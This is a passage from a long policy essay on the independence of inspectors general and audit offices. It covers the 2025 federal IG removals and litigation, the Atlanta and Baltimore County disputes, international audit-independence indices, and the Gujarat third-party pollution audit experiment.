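For decades, custom probably protected federal inspectors general more than the law did. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) recounts that President Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general on Inauguration Day in January 1981. Members of both parties objected, and the dispute faded only after he renominated five of them. L. H. Fountain, who chaired the House committee responsible, thought the removals had disrupted the offices' work, but he worried more that people would now see inspectors general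 as political appointees "who expect to be removed with each change in administrations." No President again removed inspectors general at a change of administration until 2025.

In 2008 Congress began requiring the President to give it 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general. In 2020 President Trump gave notice before removing the inspectors general of the intelligence community and the State Department. His only stated reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*, was that he no longer had confidence in them. A bipartisan group of senators replied that this was not enough. The House passed a bill that would have allowed removal only on listed grounds, but in 2022 Congress instead enacted a stricter notice rule. The President must now give both chambers a "substantive rationale, including detailed and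 case-specific reasons," and disclose any inquiry into the inspector general.

Other provisions make the rule harder to evade. The President must usually give Congress 15 days' notice before putting an inspector general on leave. During the 30 days before a removal, the President can impose leave only after finding that the inspector general may threaten employees or the government's interests. When an inspector general leaves office, a deputy they had designated takes over. The President may instead choose someone who has worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 of the previous 365 days, but only after another 30-day notice. The acting head then has 15 days to tell Congress what work was under way at the time of the removal.

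The rules on acting heads address a real weakness. In May 2020 the President replaced the Transportation Department's acting inspector general with Howard Elliott, who remained director of the department's pipeline safety agency. He was running part of the department while overseeing the office that audited it.

President Biden was the first to remove an inspector general under the 2022 wording. In March 2024 he notified Congress that he intended to remove Martin Dickman of the Railroad Retirement Board. The notice described a misconduct investigation and gave more detail than earlier notices, but Senator Chuck Grassley still considered the explanation inadequate. The statute does not assign anyone to decide whether the reasons are detailed enough, so a President who gives too little detail mainly risks criticism from Congress.

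### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, the White House personnel office dismissed 17 inspectors general by email, including all but two of those in the Cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence message, which cited "changing priorities" and made the dismissal effective immediately. The heads of the agencies they had audited then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

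The President had not given Congress notice or case-specific reasons. Hannibal "Mike" Ware, who chaired the inspectors general's council and was among those dismissed, told the White House that the council did not consider the dismissals legally sufficient. Grassley and Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, counted 18 affected offices in a letter asking the President to supply the missing information immediately. Government Executive (2025) quotes a White House statement that called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats." That statement did not meet the statute's requirements, because it accused the officials as a group instead of giving reasons for each dismissal, and it was made to the public rather than in a notice to Congress.

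Eight of the inspectors general sued in February, asking the court to declare the dismissals ineffective, stop their agencies from obstructing them and award back pay. According to The Independent's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* (2025), the government replied that the President can remove inspectors general without showing cause and need not wait 30 days after notifying Congress. The statute does not require cause, but it does require the 30-day wait, so the government also had to argue that Congress could not constitutionally limit the President in this way.

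On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes concluded, "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious" (CBS News, *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*). She nevertheless refused to reinstate the plaintiffs because an injunction requires irreparable harm, meaning an injury that a later award of money could not repair. Reyes held that losing 30 days in office was not such an injury, because the President could give proper notice and remove them again a month later. At a hearing in March, she had said that he might also put them on leave in the meantime.

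Her reasoning shows a weakness in any notice rule. The rule only delays a removal, so a court may find that an inspector general removed without notice lost only one month's work. The notice is meant mainly for Congress, which needs time to ask what the inspector general was investigating and to protect that work. Congress lost that time but was not a plaintiff, although a group of senators filed a brief supporting the inspectors general. The President had still not answered Grassley and Durbin's letter when the court ruled.

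The Senate confirms replacements, so it could also have refused to consider any nominee until it received the reasons for the removals. But in August 2025 it confirmed a new inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs while the previous one was still suing to get the job back. Senators may reasonably have preferred a confirmed inspector general to a long vacancy. Still, the President got a replacement confirmed within seven months of breaking the notice rule.

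Reyes did not decide whether the notice rule is constitutional or whether the plaintiffs are owed money. She stayed the case until the Supreme Court had ruled on the President's removal power in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that ruling, she set a timetable for both sides' motions for summary judgment, which would let her decide the case without a trial. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, whose docket runs to that month, lists the case as ongoing with no relief granted. Back pay would compensate the inspectors general and might make a future President more careful, but it would not revive any audits their successors have dropped.

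A legislature could specify the remedy for removal without notice in the law itself. The law could provide that such a removal has no effect, that the head stays in office with full access until the notice period ends, and that a court must order this without requiring proof of irreparable harm. It could also bar the government from appointing or paying a replacement during that period. For federal inspectors general, such a law would still have to survive the constitutional objection that Reyes left open.

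### Protection for cause after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Reformers have often proposed that Presidents should need cause to remove an inspector general. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court made such a requirement harder to establish. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that the Court, by six votes to three, struck down the law that let the President remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that had upheld this protection. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officers who exercise it.

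The Court reached a different result the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, upholding Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow and says it faulted the administration for not letting the governor argue her case. Much of the practical value of a for-cause rule is that it gives officials a chance to answer the charges, which they may never get under a notice rule.

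*Slaughter* did not concern inspectors general, and the Court left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers," who work under a more senior official. Federal inspectors general arguably fit this description because they are under the general supervision of their agency heads. Unlike the trade commissioners, they also do not issue regulations or decide cases. The government could answer that inspectors general subpoena private companies and some of their staff make arrests. The majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties," and these activities come close to that. An office that only audited the government and published reports would be easier to protect.

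Whether Congress can restrict the removal of an inspector general may also depend on who makes the appointment. The older decisions allowing such restrictions for inferior officers involved officers appointed by department heads, so they offer more support for protecting inspectors general appointed by agency heads than those appointed by the President. This difference would be awkward, because appointment by the leadership of the audited body otherwise protects independence less.

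A trial judge, Jesse Furman, has since relied on the older decisions. On October 26, 2026, he ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully dismissed Maurene Comey, a career federal prosecutor and the daughter of a former FBI director. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports his view that the administration was trying to overturn settled law that lets Congress regulate the removal of inferior officers. He reinstated her retroactively, with back pay from July 2025 until she took another job that December. The department told Summers and Lucas (2026), in *Judge rules that the DOJ illegally fired the daughter of former FBI*, that it would appeal. The ruling helps inspectors general only by analogy. It also came 15 months after the dismissal, long after Comey had joined a private firm. An inspector general who won the same way would be vindicated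 and receive back pay, but by then someone else would have finished or abandoned the audits.

The notice rule is easier to defend than a for-cause rule because it leaves the final decision with the President, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may cast doubt on whether Congress can impose any procedure on the removal of an inferior officer. States and cities have more freedom because the decision interprets the part of the US Constitution that concerns the President. It does not stop a city from giving its inspector general a fixed term and protection from removal without cause.

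### An empty post in Baltimore County

A government can weaken an audit office without dismissing anyone if the head's term is about to end. In Baltimore County, which is separate from the City of Baltimore, the county executive nominated the inspector general and the County Council confirmed the choice. Kelly Madigan, who founded the office, stayed on after her term ended in early 2025 while the county looked for a successor.

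The county executive, Kathy Klausmeier, nominated Khadija Walker instead of Madigan. The council rejected Walker by five votes to two in August 2025. Councilman Mike Ertel said he received more emails and calls about this than about anything else in his time on the council (CBS News, *Baltimore County voters back changes to how inspector general is appointed*). Julian Jones, then a council member, complained during the vote that fairness had given way to "mob rule." Madigan resigned at the end of the year to take the same job in Howard County, and the post has been empty since.

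The council's power to reject nominees stopped the executive from installing an inspector general the council did not want, but the council could not make the executive nominate someone it would accept. The delay that followed was partly justified, because the council decided to wait until voters could choose a new method of appointment. More than 70% of voters approved a county charter amendment in November 2026. Jones, by then the county executive-elect, welcomed the result and called the long vacancy "sort of shameful."

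Under the amendment, a board of seven will choose the inspector general. The county executive and the council appoint one member each, and the chair of the county's Ethics Commission selects the other five. All must have a background in accounting, fraud investigation, law or academia. This takes the decision away from the politicians whose conduct the office examines, but it lets one person appoint a majority of the board. The board's independence will therefore depend a good deal on who chooses the commission's chair.

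Officials hope to have an inspector general in place by mid-2027, about a year and a half after Madigan left. An appointment board alone would not have prevented this gap, because a board can also be slow or disagree. A law could set a deadline for the board's choice and let the previous head stay until then with full protection from removal. If the head has already left, the office's senior deputy could take over automatically, as in federal law. But an acting head who wants the permanent job has a reason not to offend whoever makes the appointment. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington has put vacancies at over 55% of presidentially appointed inspector general posts, so acting heads are now common.

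### Atlanta changes its inspector general's powers

Atlanta created its Office of Inspector General in 2020, after city officials went to prison in a bribery scandal. By 2024 the inspector general, Shannon Manigault, was in open conflict with Mayor Andre Dickens's administration. A city task force reviewed the office and recommended changes to its responsibilities and limits. Months later, the City Council considered an ordinance backed by the mayor's office.

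Manigault said the campaign was retaliation. Axios' *Atlanta's inspector general resigns from office amid Council vote* reports her claim that "people who have been the subjects of our investigations" had bullied and threatened her and her staff. She also accused the administration of spreading misinformation about her work. The office's governing board and the national Association of Inspectors General supported her, and the association said she had followed accepted practice.

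Members of city employees' unions also came to council meetings over several months to describe a "culture of fear" around the office's investigations. Officials accused Manigault of placing hidden cameras in City Hall, seizing employees' personal devices and turning up at their homes. She denied taking personal devices and said her office had made one home visit, to reach an employee who worked remotely. An employee who may lose a job over an interview has good reason to want a lawyer present, even if the investigator is honest.

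Two weeks before the council voted, the city attorney, Patrise Perkins-Hooker, sent Manigault a cease-and-desist letter asserting that disclaimers on about 50 subpoenas violated Georgia law. The letter was the opinion of a lawyer for the audited government. Some coverage counted this as at least 50 violations. If the office used the same wording on a standard form, one drafting error could account for most of them, which would be a real fault but easy to correct. Bernie Tokarz, a lobbyist whom Manigault had recommended barring from city business, made a more serious allegation in a federal lawsuit, that the office had obtained his bank records unlawfully and violated his constitutional rights. He had a personal grievance against her, but a court could test the claim without relying on his motives.

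On February 17, 2025, Manigault announced her resignation. Hours later the council passed the ordinance by 14 votes to one. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *City Council OKs legislative overhaul of Atlanta’s inspector general* (2025) describes its main provisions:

- employees may have legal representation in investigative interviews, and prosecutors cannot use what they say there;
- the office may not use covert surveillance technology;
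- the inspector general must follow a new process to request records;
- the office's investigations are "administrative in nature," although it may still look into illegal activity and refer cases to prosecutors.

The council dropped a proposal to let the mayor appoint members of the office's governing board, which would have been the most direct threat to the office's independence, so it did not simply approve the mayor's plan. The protections for employees answered real complaints, but the change to records requests is harder to justify on the same grounds, because files that belong to the city are not an employee's private property. Manigault argued that the process would impede her work and warned that the office might have to abandon serious investigations already under way.

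Some of the people making these decisions had a stake in them. Councilman Michael Julian Bond accused Manigault of "corrupt acts" during the debate. Her office had questioned his connections to a lobbyist with city contracts, though the inquiry found no wrongdoing by him. The mayor did not get the power to appoint the governing board, but Manigault and three board members, including the former chair, Nichola Hines, still resigned on the same day. Rules on removal did not help the office keep its head, since she had resigned.

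### Checks that do not depend on the audited government

Atlanta could have dealt with most of the complaints without letting the audited government decide how the office obtained records. A council can give employees a right to a lawyer in every internal investigation, whichever city office conducts it. Such a rule would also bind the mayor's investigators, so it would be harder to use against one auditor.

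A judge should decide disputes over subpoenas. The law could require the office to notify people before it obtains their bank records, unless a judge agrees that notice would lead someone to destroy evidence. The people notified could then ask a court to cancel the subpoena. The city attorney could raise the same objections in court but could not impose them by letter. In the City of Baltimore, too, the government's lawyer tried to decide the scope of the inspector general's subpoenas.

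Complaints about an investigator's behavior need to go to a different body. Atlanta's governing board could have heard them, but employees might not have trusted its verdict because it had backed Manigault throughout. A small panel with a retired judge, an inspector general from another city and someone nominated by the employees' unions would be more credible to both sides. The panel could order changes in interview practice or recommend removal for cause, but it should have no power over which cases the office opens.

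Legislators still need to be able to correct a badly written law. To stop them from using that power against an auditor, a government can entrench the office's main protections in a charter or constitution. INTOSAI's Lima Declaration recommends this for rules on removal. Requiring a larger council majority would not have stopped Atlanta's ordinance, which received 14 of 15 votes, but requiring voters' approval would at least have forced the council to defend each change in public.

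Entrenchment protects mistakes as well as safeguards, and a vague subpoena power in a charter may take years to fix. Voters also do not always support the auditor, particularly if a well-funded mayor campaigns against the office. It is therefore better to entrench only a few things, such as the office's existence, the appointment and removal of its head, its right of access and its power to go to court. Interview procedures and the use of cameras can stay in ordinary law, where a council can adjust them as problems appear.

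National legislatures can do less of this, because one legislature generally cannot stop the next from repealing an ordinary statute, and constitutions are hard to amend. They can still make it less tempting to change the law to end a particular investigation. A statute could exempt open cases from any new limit on the office's powers and delay the limit until after the next election. A later legislature could repeal that provision too, but it would have to do so openly while the investigation was still running.

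## Independence in law compared with independence in practice

The disputes in Washington, Chicago, Baltimore and Atlanta involved only a few offices and became public because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show whether offices with stronger statutes usually act more independently. Answering that question requires comparable information on many offices, including those that never make the news. The World Bank and INTOSAI's development body collect such information for supreme audit institutions, and a few American studies cover inspectors general.

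### The World Bank's index

Lenders to governments, such as the World Bank, often rely on national auditors to check how the money is spent. World Bank staff assessed the audit offices of 118 client countries between October 2019 and May 2021 for the *Supreme Audit Institutions Independence Index* (2021). They asked ten questions about each office's legal framework, the appointment of its head, its money, staff and mandate, its access to records, its reporting, and its freedom to run itself and choose its audits. A yes earned 1 point, a partial yes 0.5 and a no 0. The average total was 7.01 out of 10.

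| Level of independence | Score | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10 | 2 (Seychelles and South Africa) |
| High | 9–9.5 | 17 |
| Substantial | 8–8.5 | 33 |
| Moderate | 6–7.5 | 37 |
| Low | 0–5.5 | 29 |

Countries did worst on finance and staffing, and much better on access to records.

| Indicator | Countries scoring 1 | Countries scoring 0.5 | Countries scoring 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
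| Financial autonomy | 28 | 60 | 30 | 0.49 |
| Staffing autonomy | 22 | 73 | 23 | 0.50 |
| Access to records | 78 | 38 | 2 | 0.82 |

A score of 0.5 can mean different things. On staffing, an office scores 0.5 if it chooses its own people but must follow government pay rules. US federal inspectors general work under roughly these conditions, so a partial score does not necessarily mean the government picks its own auditors. To get a full score on finance, an office must be able to propose its budget, receive the approved money, and appeal directly to the legislature if the money falls short.

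The access indicator is the most useful for comparing law with practice. Assessors were to give 0 where auditors had no legal right to records, 0.5 where they had a legal right to complete access but did not get it, and 1 where they had the right and got the access. If assessors followed this rule, 116 countries gave their auditors a right of access, and 38 of those, about a third, failed to honor it. The true proportion may be higher, because the World Bank also observed that auditors in most countries had qualified their opinions on financial statements for lack of sufficient information, which is hard to reconcile with 78 countries scoring 1.

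The World Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) summarizes a newer assessment of 120 countries, which again found weaknesses in staffing and finance. The summary gives no distribution of scores, so the 2021 figures remain the most detailed. El-Chami's *Perspectives from the World bank on SAI Independence through the Independence Index* dates the newer assessment to 2023. It reports progress in transparency and operational autonomy, but also a wide gap between formal independence and practice in many countries.

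The index does not capture that gap well. In 2021 China, Russia, Azerbaijan and Sudan all received "high" grades, although it is hard to believe that an auditor in any of them could safely publish a report that embarrassed the country's leaders. A government can adopt a good audit law and still discourage unwelcome audits by other means. The assessors used professional judgment as well as legal texts, but they did not discuss the results with the audit offices, which might have corrected them. Several indicators also combine law and practice in a single score, so a reader who sees a total of 8 cannot tell whether the country lost points for its law or its practice.

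Higher scores on the 2021 index are only weakly associated with less perceived corruption. The correlation was 0.22, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. The index's correlation with income per person was higher, at 0.34, so wealth might explain part of even that weak link. Its correlation with budget openness was 0.51 among the 64 countries with data on both, partly because both measures reward governments that publish financial documents. The World Bank's newer summary says that strong independence goes with less corruption, better fiscal management and more public trust, but it gives no figures.

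### What the audit offices report

The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which helps supreme audit institutions build capacity, surveys these offices about every three years. IDI's *Institutional Capacities*, a chapter of its 2023 stocktaking report, draws on answers from 166 offices. The 2023 report is still the latest edition, since IDI's *Independent SAIs Work Stream Operational Plan 2026* (2025) scheduled the next survey to launch in 2026.

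Lagos and Rudloff, in *Scanning Supreme Audit Institutions Independence*, break down by activity the answers to a question about how free the offices were from interference by the legislature or the executive in 2020–2022.

| Activity | Offices reporting full freedom |
|---|---|
| Submitting the annual report | 75% |
| Planning and conducting audits | 74% |
| Choosing what to audit | 72% |
| Following up audits | 69% |
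| Deciding the content and timing of reports | 68% |
| Publishing reports | 66% |
| Managing the office | 57% |
| Getting timely access to information | 46% |
| Managing the budget | 41% |

Governments seem to interfere more with the money and records an audit requires than with the audit itself. Lagos and Rudloff call this indirect interference. It is harder to prove than an order to stop an audit, because a finance ministry can blame a late payment on ordinary budget problems. Seventy-three offices, or 44%, told IDI that the executive had interfered with their budget process, for example by cutting the proposed budget or holding back payments. About three-quarters must send their budget to the finance ministry before the legislature sees it.

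In 80% of countries, the law protects the head of the audit office through rules on dismissal, immunity and tenure, but only 43% of offices can appeal to a supreme court or similar body against interference by the executive. One in ten heads reported undue executive interference in their audit work in 2021–2023. Such interference was more common in the Caribbean and in French-speaking sub-Saharan Africa. In French-speaking sub-Saharan Africa, 47% of offices lack legal protection against unlawful dismissal of the head. This lack of protection may contribute to interference, but both regions also have the lowest independence scores overall, so it may be only one of several causes.

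The two international sources differ on access to records. World Bank staff gave full marks to 66% of countries, while only 46% of the offices IDI surveyed reported full access. The auditors likely counted delays that outsiders did not see, and the World Bank's assessors were told to disregard isolated refusals that were later corrected. Differences in the countries covered probably do not explain the gap, because IDI's survey includes rich countries that the World Bank left out, where access is presumably better. I trust the auditors more on this point.

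#### Whether independence is declining

IDI's average independence score in 2023 was 73 out of 100, and its report was the third in a row to find a decline. Among offices that answered both of the last two surveys, the fall was only one point. The share of offices with full access to information fell from 70% in 2017 to 44% in the next survey, according to INTOSAI's *Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions (SAIs)* (2025). It rose to 46% in the latest survey, but the average score for access dropped by three points because more offices reported limited access or none. The OECD's *Safeguarding the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* gives 44% for the latest survey, but that seems to be the previous survey's figure.

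A fall of 26 points in three years is so large that different kinds of office may have answered each time. Pandemic restrictions could also have contributed, but in 2023 IDI did not find a very distinct difference in access between offices that had audited pandemic spending and those that had not. IDI thought lasting weaknesses in public administration were a more likely explanation.

#### Democracy and informal support

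Audit offices in democracies report both better laws and more freedom. In liberal democracies, 62% of offices consider their legal framework fully adequate, compared with 32% elsewhere, and freedom to choose audits is nearly twice as common as in closed autocracies. Good statutes may produce that freedom, but a government that already tolerates criticism is also more likely to pass a good statute and obey it. After its previous survey, IDI tried to separate these influences statistically but concluded that the data and the number of offices made strong causal claims difficult.

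OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) argues that legal safeguards are not enough on their own. Of the main factors that audit offices said strengthened their independence, 58% were informal, such as trust, professional norms and working relationships. An office with a good reputation has allies when a government attacks it, and attempts to weaken an office often begin with attacks on its credibility. This fits what happened in Atlanta and Baltimore. But the 58% is a share of the factors named and doesn't measure how much each one matters. Auditors may also be more likely to name a good relationship with a minister than a law that works, because they take the law for granted.

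### Studies of what offices produce

Kempf and Cabrera (2019) come closest to a direct test in *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General*. They compared 54 US offices from April 2005 to September 2015, using the numbers of audits completed and investigations closed in each office's 21 half-yearly reports. If the law fully insulated the offices from politics, their output should not change with the presidency or with control of Congress.

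Inspector general offices whose heads the President appoints with Senate consent were more productive than those whose heads the agency appoints. This favors outside appointment, but Senate-confirmed inspectors general mostly work in the largest agencies, which have more to audit, so the effect of appointment is hard to separate from that of size. Output also varied with who was president and with how close the office was to the President, though audits and investigations followed different patterns. This variation suggests that the statute's protection is incomplete. Kempf and Cabrera found no evidence of improper pressure, and the variation does not prove it, because a new president also brings new programs for auditors to examine.

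The evidence that vacancies harm inspector general offices is weaker than the criticism of them might suggest. Government Executive's *Acting Inspectors General Can Get More Done Than You Might Think* (2018) describes a GAO survey of nine acting inspectors general and a random sample of employees who had worked under one. Both groups said that having an acting head generally had not affected the office's ability to do its work. About 36% of employees saw harm to morale, 44% saw no effect and 10% saw a benefit. Most permanent inspectors general who responded did not consider acting heads inherently less independent, but a similar majority thought acting heads looked less independent, especially when applying for the permanent job.

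Tyler and Jones (2018), in *The Watchdogs After Forty Years*, took the opposite view. With the help of five former inspectors general, they argued that offices work best under a permanent head, who can set long-term priorities, while an acting head may lack direction. At the time, 13 of 73 inspector general posts were vacant. Both views could be right if an acting head keeps routine work moving but avoids audits that would cause conflict. Employees answering a survey may not know about an audit that nobody proposed. The choice of acting head also matters. In 2007, GAO warned that the State Department's extended use of agency managers as temporary heads of its inspector general's office was inconsistent with professional independence standards.

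In IDI's survey, offices that reported having enough money scored 82 on the independence index, compared with 64 for the others. Of the offices with enough money, 60% considered their staff adequate in both number and skill, compared with 10% of the others. The staffing gap is plausible, since auditors have to be paid. The gap in independence scores is partly a result of the survey's design, because the index includes questions about financial autonomy and the same people answered the questions on independence and on funding.

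Inspectors general in US Cabinet departments have recently issued fewer reports. A change in the statute cannot explain the fall, because the Inspector General Act protected their offices both before and after it. At the Education Department, the Partnership for Public Service found 66% fewer audit reports. But only two Cabinet departments kept their inspectors general, which is too few to separate the effect of removing the others from other causes.

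An office can also raise any of these output figures by doing easier work. Tyler and Jones complained that the reporting rules encourage many inspectors general to pursue small projects that improve their statistics. An office afraid of its agency head could publish dozens of sound reports on travel claims and look more productive than one that spent the year investigating the head's own decisions. Counts of recommendations carried out have the same problem, because an agency will readily accept a recommendation that puts no burden on it.

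### Why visible disputes mislead

Public conflict is an even less reliable measure of independence. Suppose two offices each come across ten matters a year that management would prefer to hide. The first has a strong statute and good lawyers, so it demands the records in eight of them. Management refuses four times, and the office eventually wins two of those disputes, so it has four public disputes and examines six matters. The second office has a weak statute and asks for records only once, about the least sensitive matter, and management agrees. It has no disputes and examines one matter, so it would look more independent to anyone who judged by the absence of conflict.

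A lack of court cases can also mean that a safeguard is working. Where the law is clear and a court would enforce it quickly, management has little reason not to comply, so the cases that reach a judge tend to involve unclear laws or unusually stubborn officials. The court cases over inspectors general therefore show how a safeguard can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens.

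Counts of complaints raise the same difficulty. IDI, which runs a service that takes up reported threats to audit offices' independence, counted three cases in 2020 and seven or eight a year in 2021–2023. It took the increase as a sign of rising interference, but more auditors may simply have learned about the service. OECD/IDI's later total of 18 cases for 2018–2025 is lower than the 21 or more that IDI's yearly figures give for 2021–2023 alone, so the two counts apparently use different definitions.

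Self-reporting could bias the surveys in either direction. An office that wants a bigger budget may exaggerate its troubles, while a head who fears dismissal, or who was appointed for loyalty, may report none. The risk of underreporting is greatest in authoritarian countries, yet offices there still report more interference than offices elsewhere, which makes that finding more credible.

Legislatures often strengthen a statute after a bad conflict, as Congress did in 2016 after the FBI withheld records. A simple comparison could therefore find strong laws in the places with the worst behavior, which would make the laws look ineffective. The link with democracy creates the opposite bias, by making laws look effective where governments would have cooperated anyway, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

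### A better comparison

A more convincing study would follow the same offices before and after one safeguard changed and compare them with similar offices where it did not. The 2008 rule on independent counsel might allow this, because some inspectors general still used agency lawyers when it passed, while others already had their own.

Suppose that after the change, the share of requested records that the first group received within 30 days rose from 60% to 75%, while the second group's share rose from 70% to 78%. The first group gained 15 points and the second 8, so the best estimate of the effect of having one's own counsel is 7 points. Subtracting the second group's gain removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new president or the other provisions of the 2008 Act. The method works only if the two groups' rates had been moving in parallel before the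 change.

The study would be difficult. Few presidentially appointed inspectors general relied on agency lawyers even in 1995, so most of the useful cases would have to come from smaller agencies. The Project on Government Oversight surveyed all 64 statutory inspectors general shortly before the 2008 Act, and the responses from 49 offices might help identify the two groups. Researchers would also need the offices' logs of requests, with dates and redactions, because published reports rarely mention when files arrived months late.

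Better lawyers might also encourage an office to request more sensitive records, so the share of requests that succeed could fall even as the office became more independent. Researchers can address this by comparing requests made in audits that the law requires every year, such as financial statement audits, where the auditor cannot avoid the subject. These audits are seldom the ones management most wants to stop, so researchers should separately count how often the office examined decisions by the agency's leadership.

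Future reforms could produce better evidence with little extra work. If Maryland exempted its local inspectors general from the public records law, it could require them to log requests for a year before the change. Counties that already gave direct access would serve as the comparison. A government introducing a new safeguard across many offices could also choose by lottery which offices received it first. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat used random assignment to test new rules for private pollution auditors.

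## Inspectors of private companies

A city department and its inspector general belong to the same government, but a company is a separate legal person with rights against the state. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches covers business premises and papers, so inspectors usually need the company's consent, a warrant, or a demand that the company can contest before it faces a penalty. But companies, unlike individuals, have no right against self-incrimination, so they must produce documents under a valid subpoena even if the documents prove a violation.

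Companies also have secrets with a market value, and a firm can lose its lead over competitors if a formula leaks. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so a government that promises to keep a trade secret confidential and then discloses it may owe compensation. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can go to prison. These rules mainly restrict what inspectors may publish, so laws can still let them read almost everything.

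Unlike an inspector general, a regulator can fine a private company or withdraw its operating license. These powers are of little use if the regulator does not know what the company is doing, and many laws leave the job of finding out to a private auditor whom the company chooses and pays.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required private pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Farmers had sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the High Court ordered the audits in response, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each factory hired an audit firm, which measured the factory's pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

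The rules required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed their certificates to be revoked for inaccurate reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the readings.

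The researchers and the regulator tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
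2. A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks were unannounced.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

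Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

#### What the auditors and plants did

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from their boilers, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. This suggests that auditors were making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all the pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

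The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more violations at the plants under the new ones, so better auditors moving to the new system cannot explain the improvement.

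A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

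The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. When an inspection found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was between 1 and 1.5 times the limit. More accurate audits seem to have changed plants' behavior where a serious penalty was likely.

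Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out some of the cost of reducing pollution.

#### Which reform did the work

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which part made auditors more honest. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected most parts to work poorly alone.

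| Reform used alone | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | The fee could still be too low to pay for real measurements |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | The plant could still look for a lenient auditor |
| Higher pay | The auditor could keep the extra money and skip the measurements |
| Back-checks | An auditor known for leniency could still win more business |

Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. Among plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if a college had recently checked one of their clients. Both findings suggest that checking mattered, but neither comes from a randomized comparison of the reforms.

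The uncertainty matters because Gujarat adopted only part of the package. In 2015 the regulator introduced software that assigns auditors at random, and plants now pay a fixed cost, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL, the research network whose members ran the experiment, reports that the regulator has integrated the tested reforms into its strategy. But 3ie, which helped fund the research, found that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the auditors' reports themselves and not sending anyone back to the plants to repeat the measurements. The 80% reduction in false reports is evidence only for the full package, and the permanent system may be much weaker if auditors in the experiment were honest mainly because they feared back-checks.

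Officials did not tell 3ie why they had left out the back-checks, but 3ie suggested that the reason might be a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, had no system of private auditors to reform. They considered versions of the scheme but kept rules that let companies certify their own compliance.

### Three American models

The United States has several kinds of inspector who do not depend on a fee negotiated with the company they inspect. Three of them differ in how they are funded and how they get access to the companies.

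| Inspector | Legal basis | Who pays | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | Public companies and securities brokers, through an annual levy | The working papers and staff of audit firms, which must register with the Board |
| Federal Reserve bank examiners | Federal Reserve Act and Bank Holding Company Act | The Federal Reserve, from its own income; large banks also pay a supervisory fee, which goes to the Treasury | The bank's books, managers and staff |
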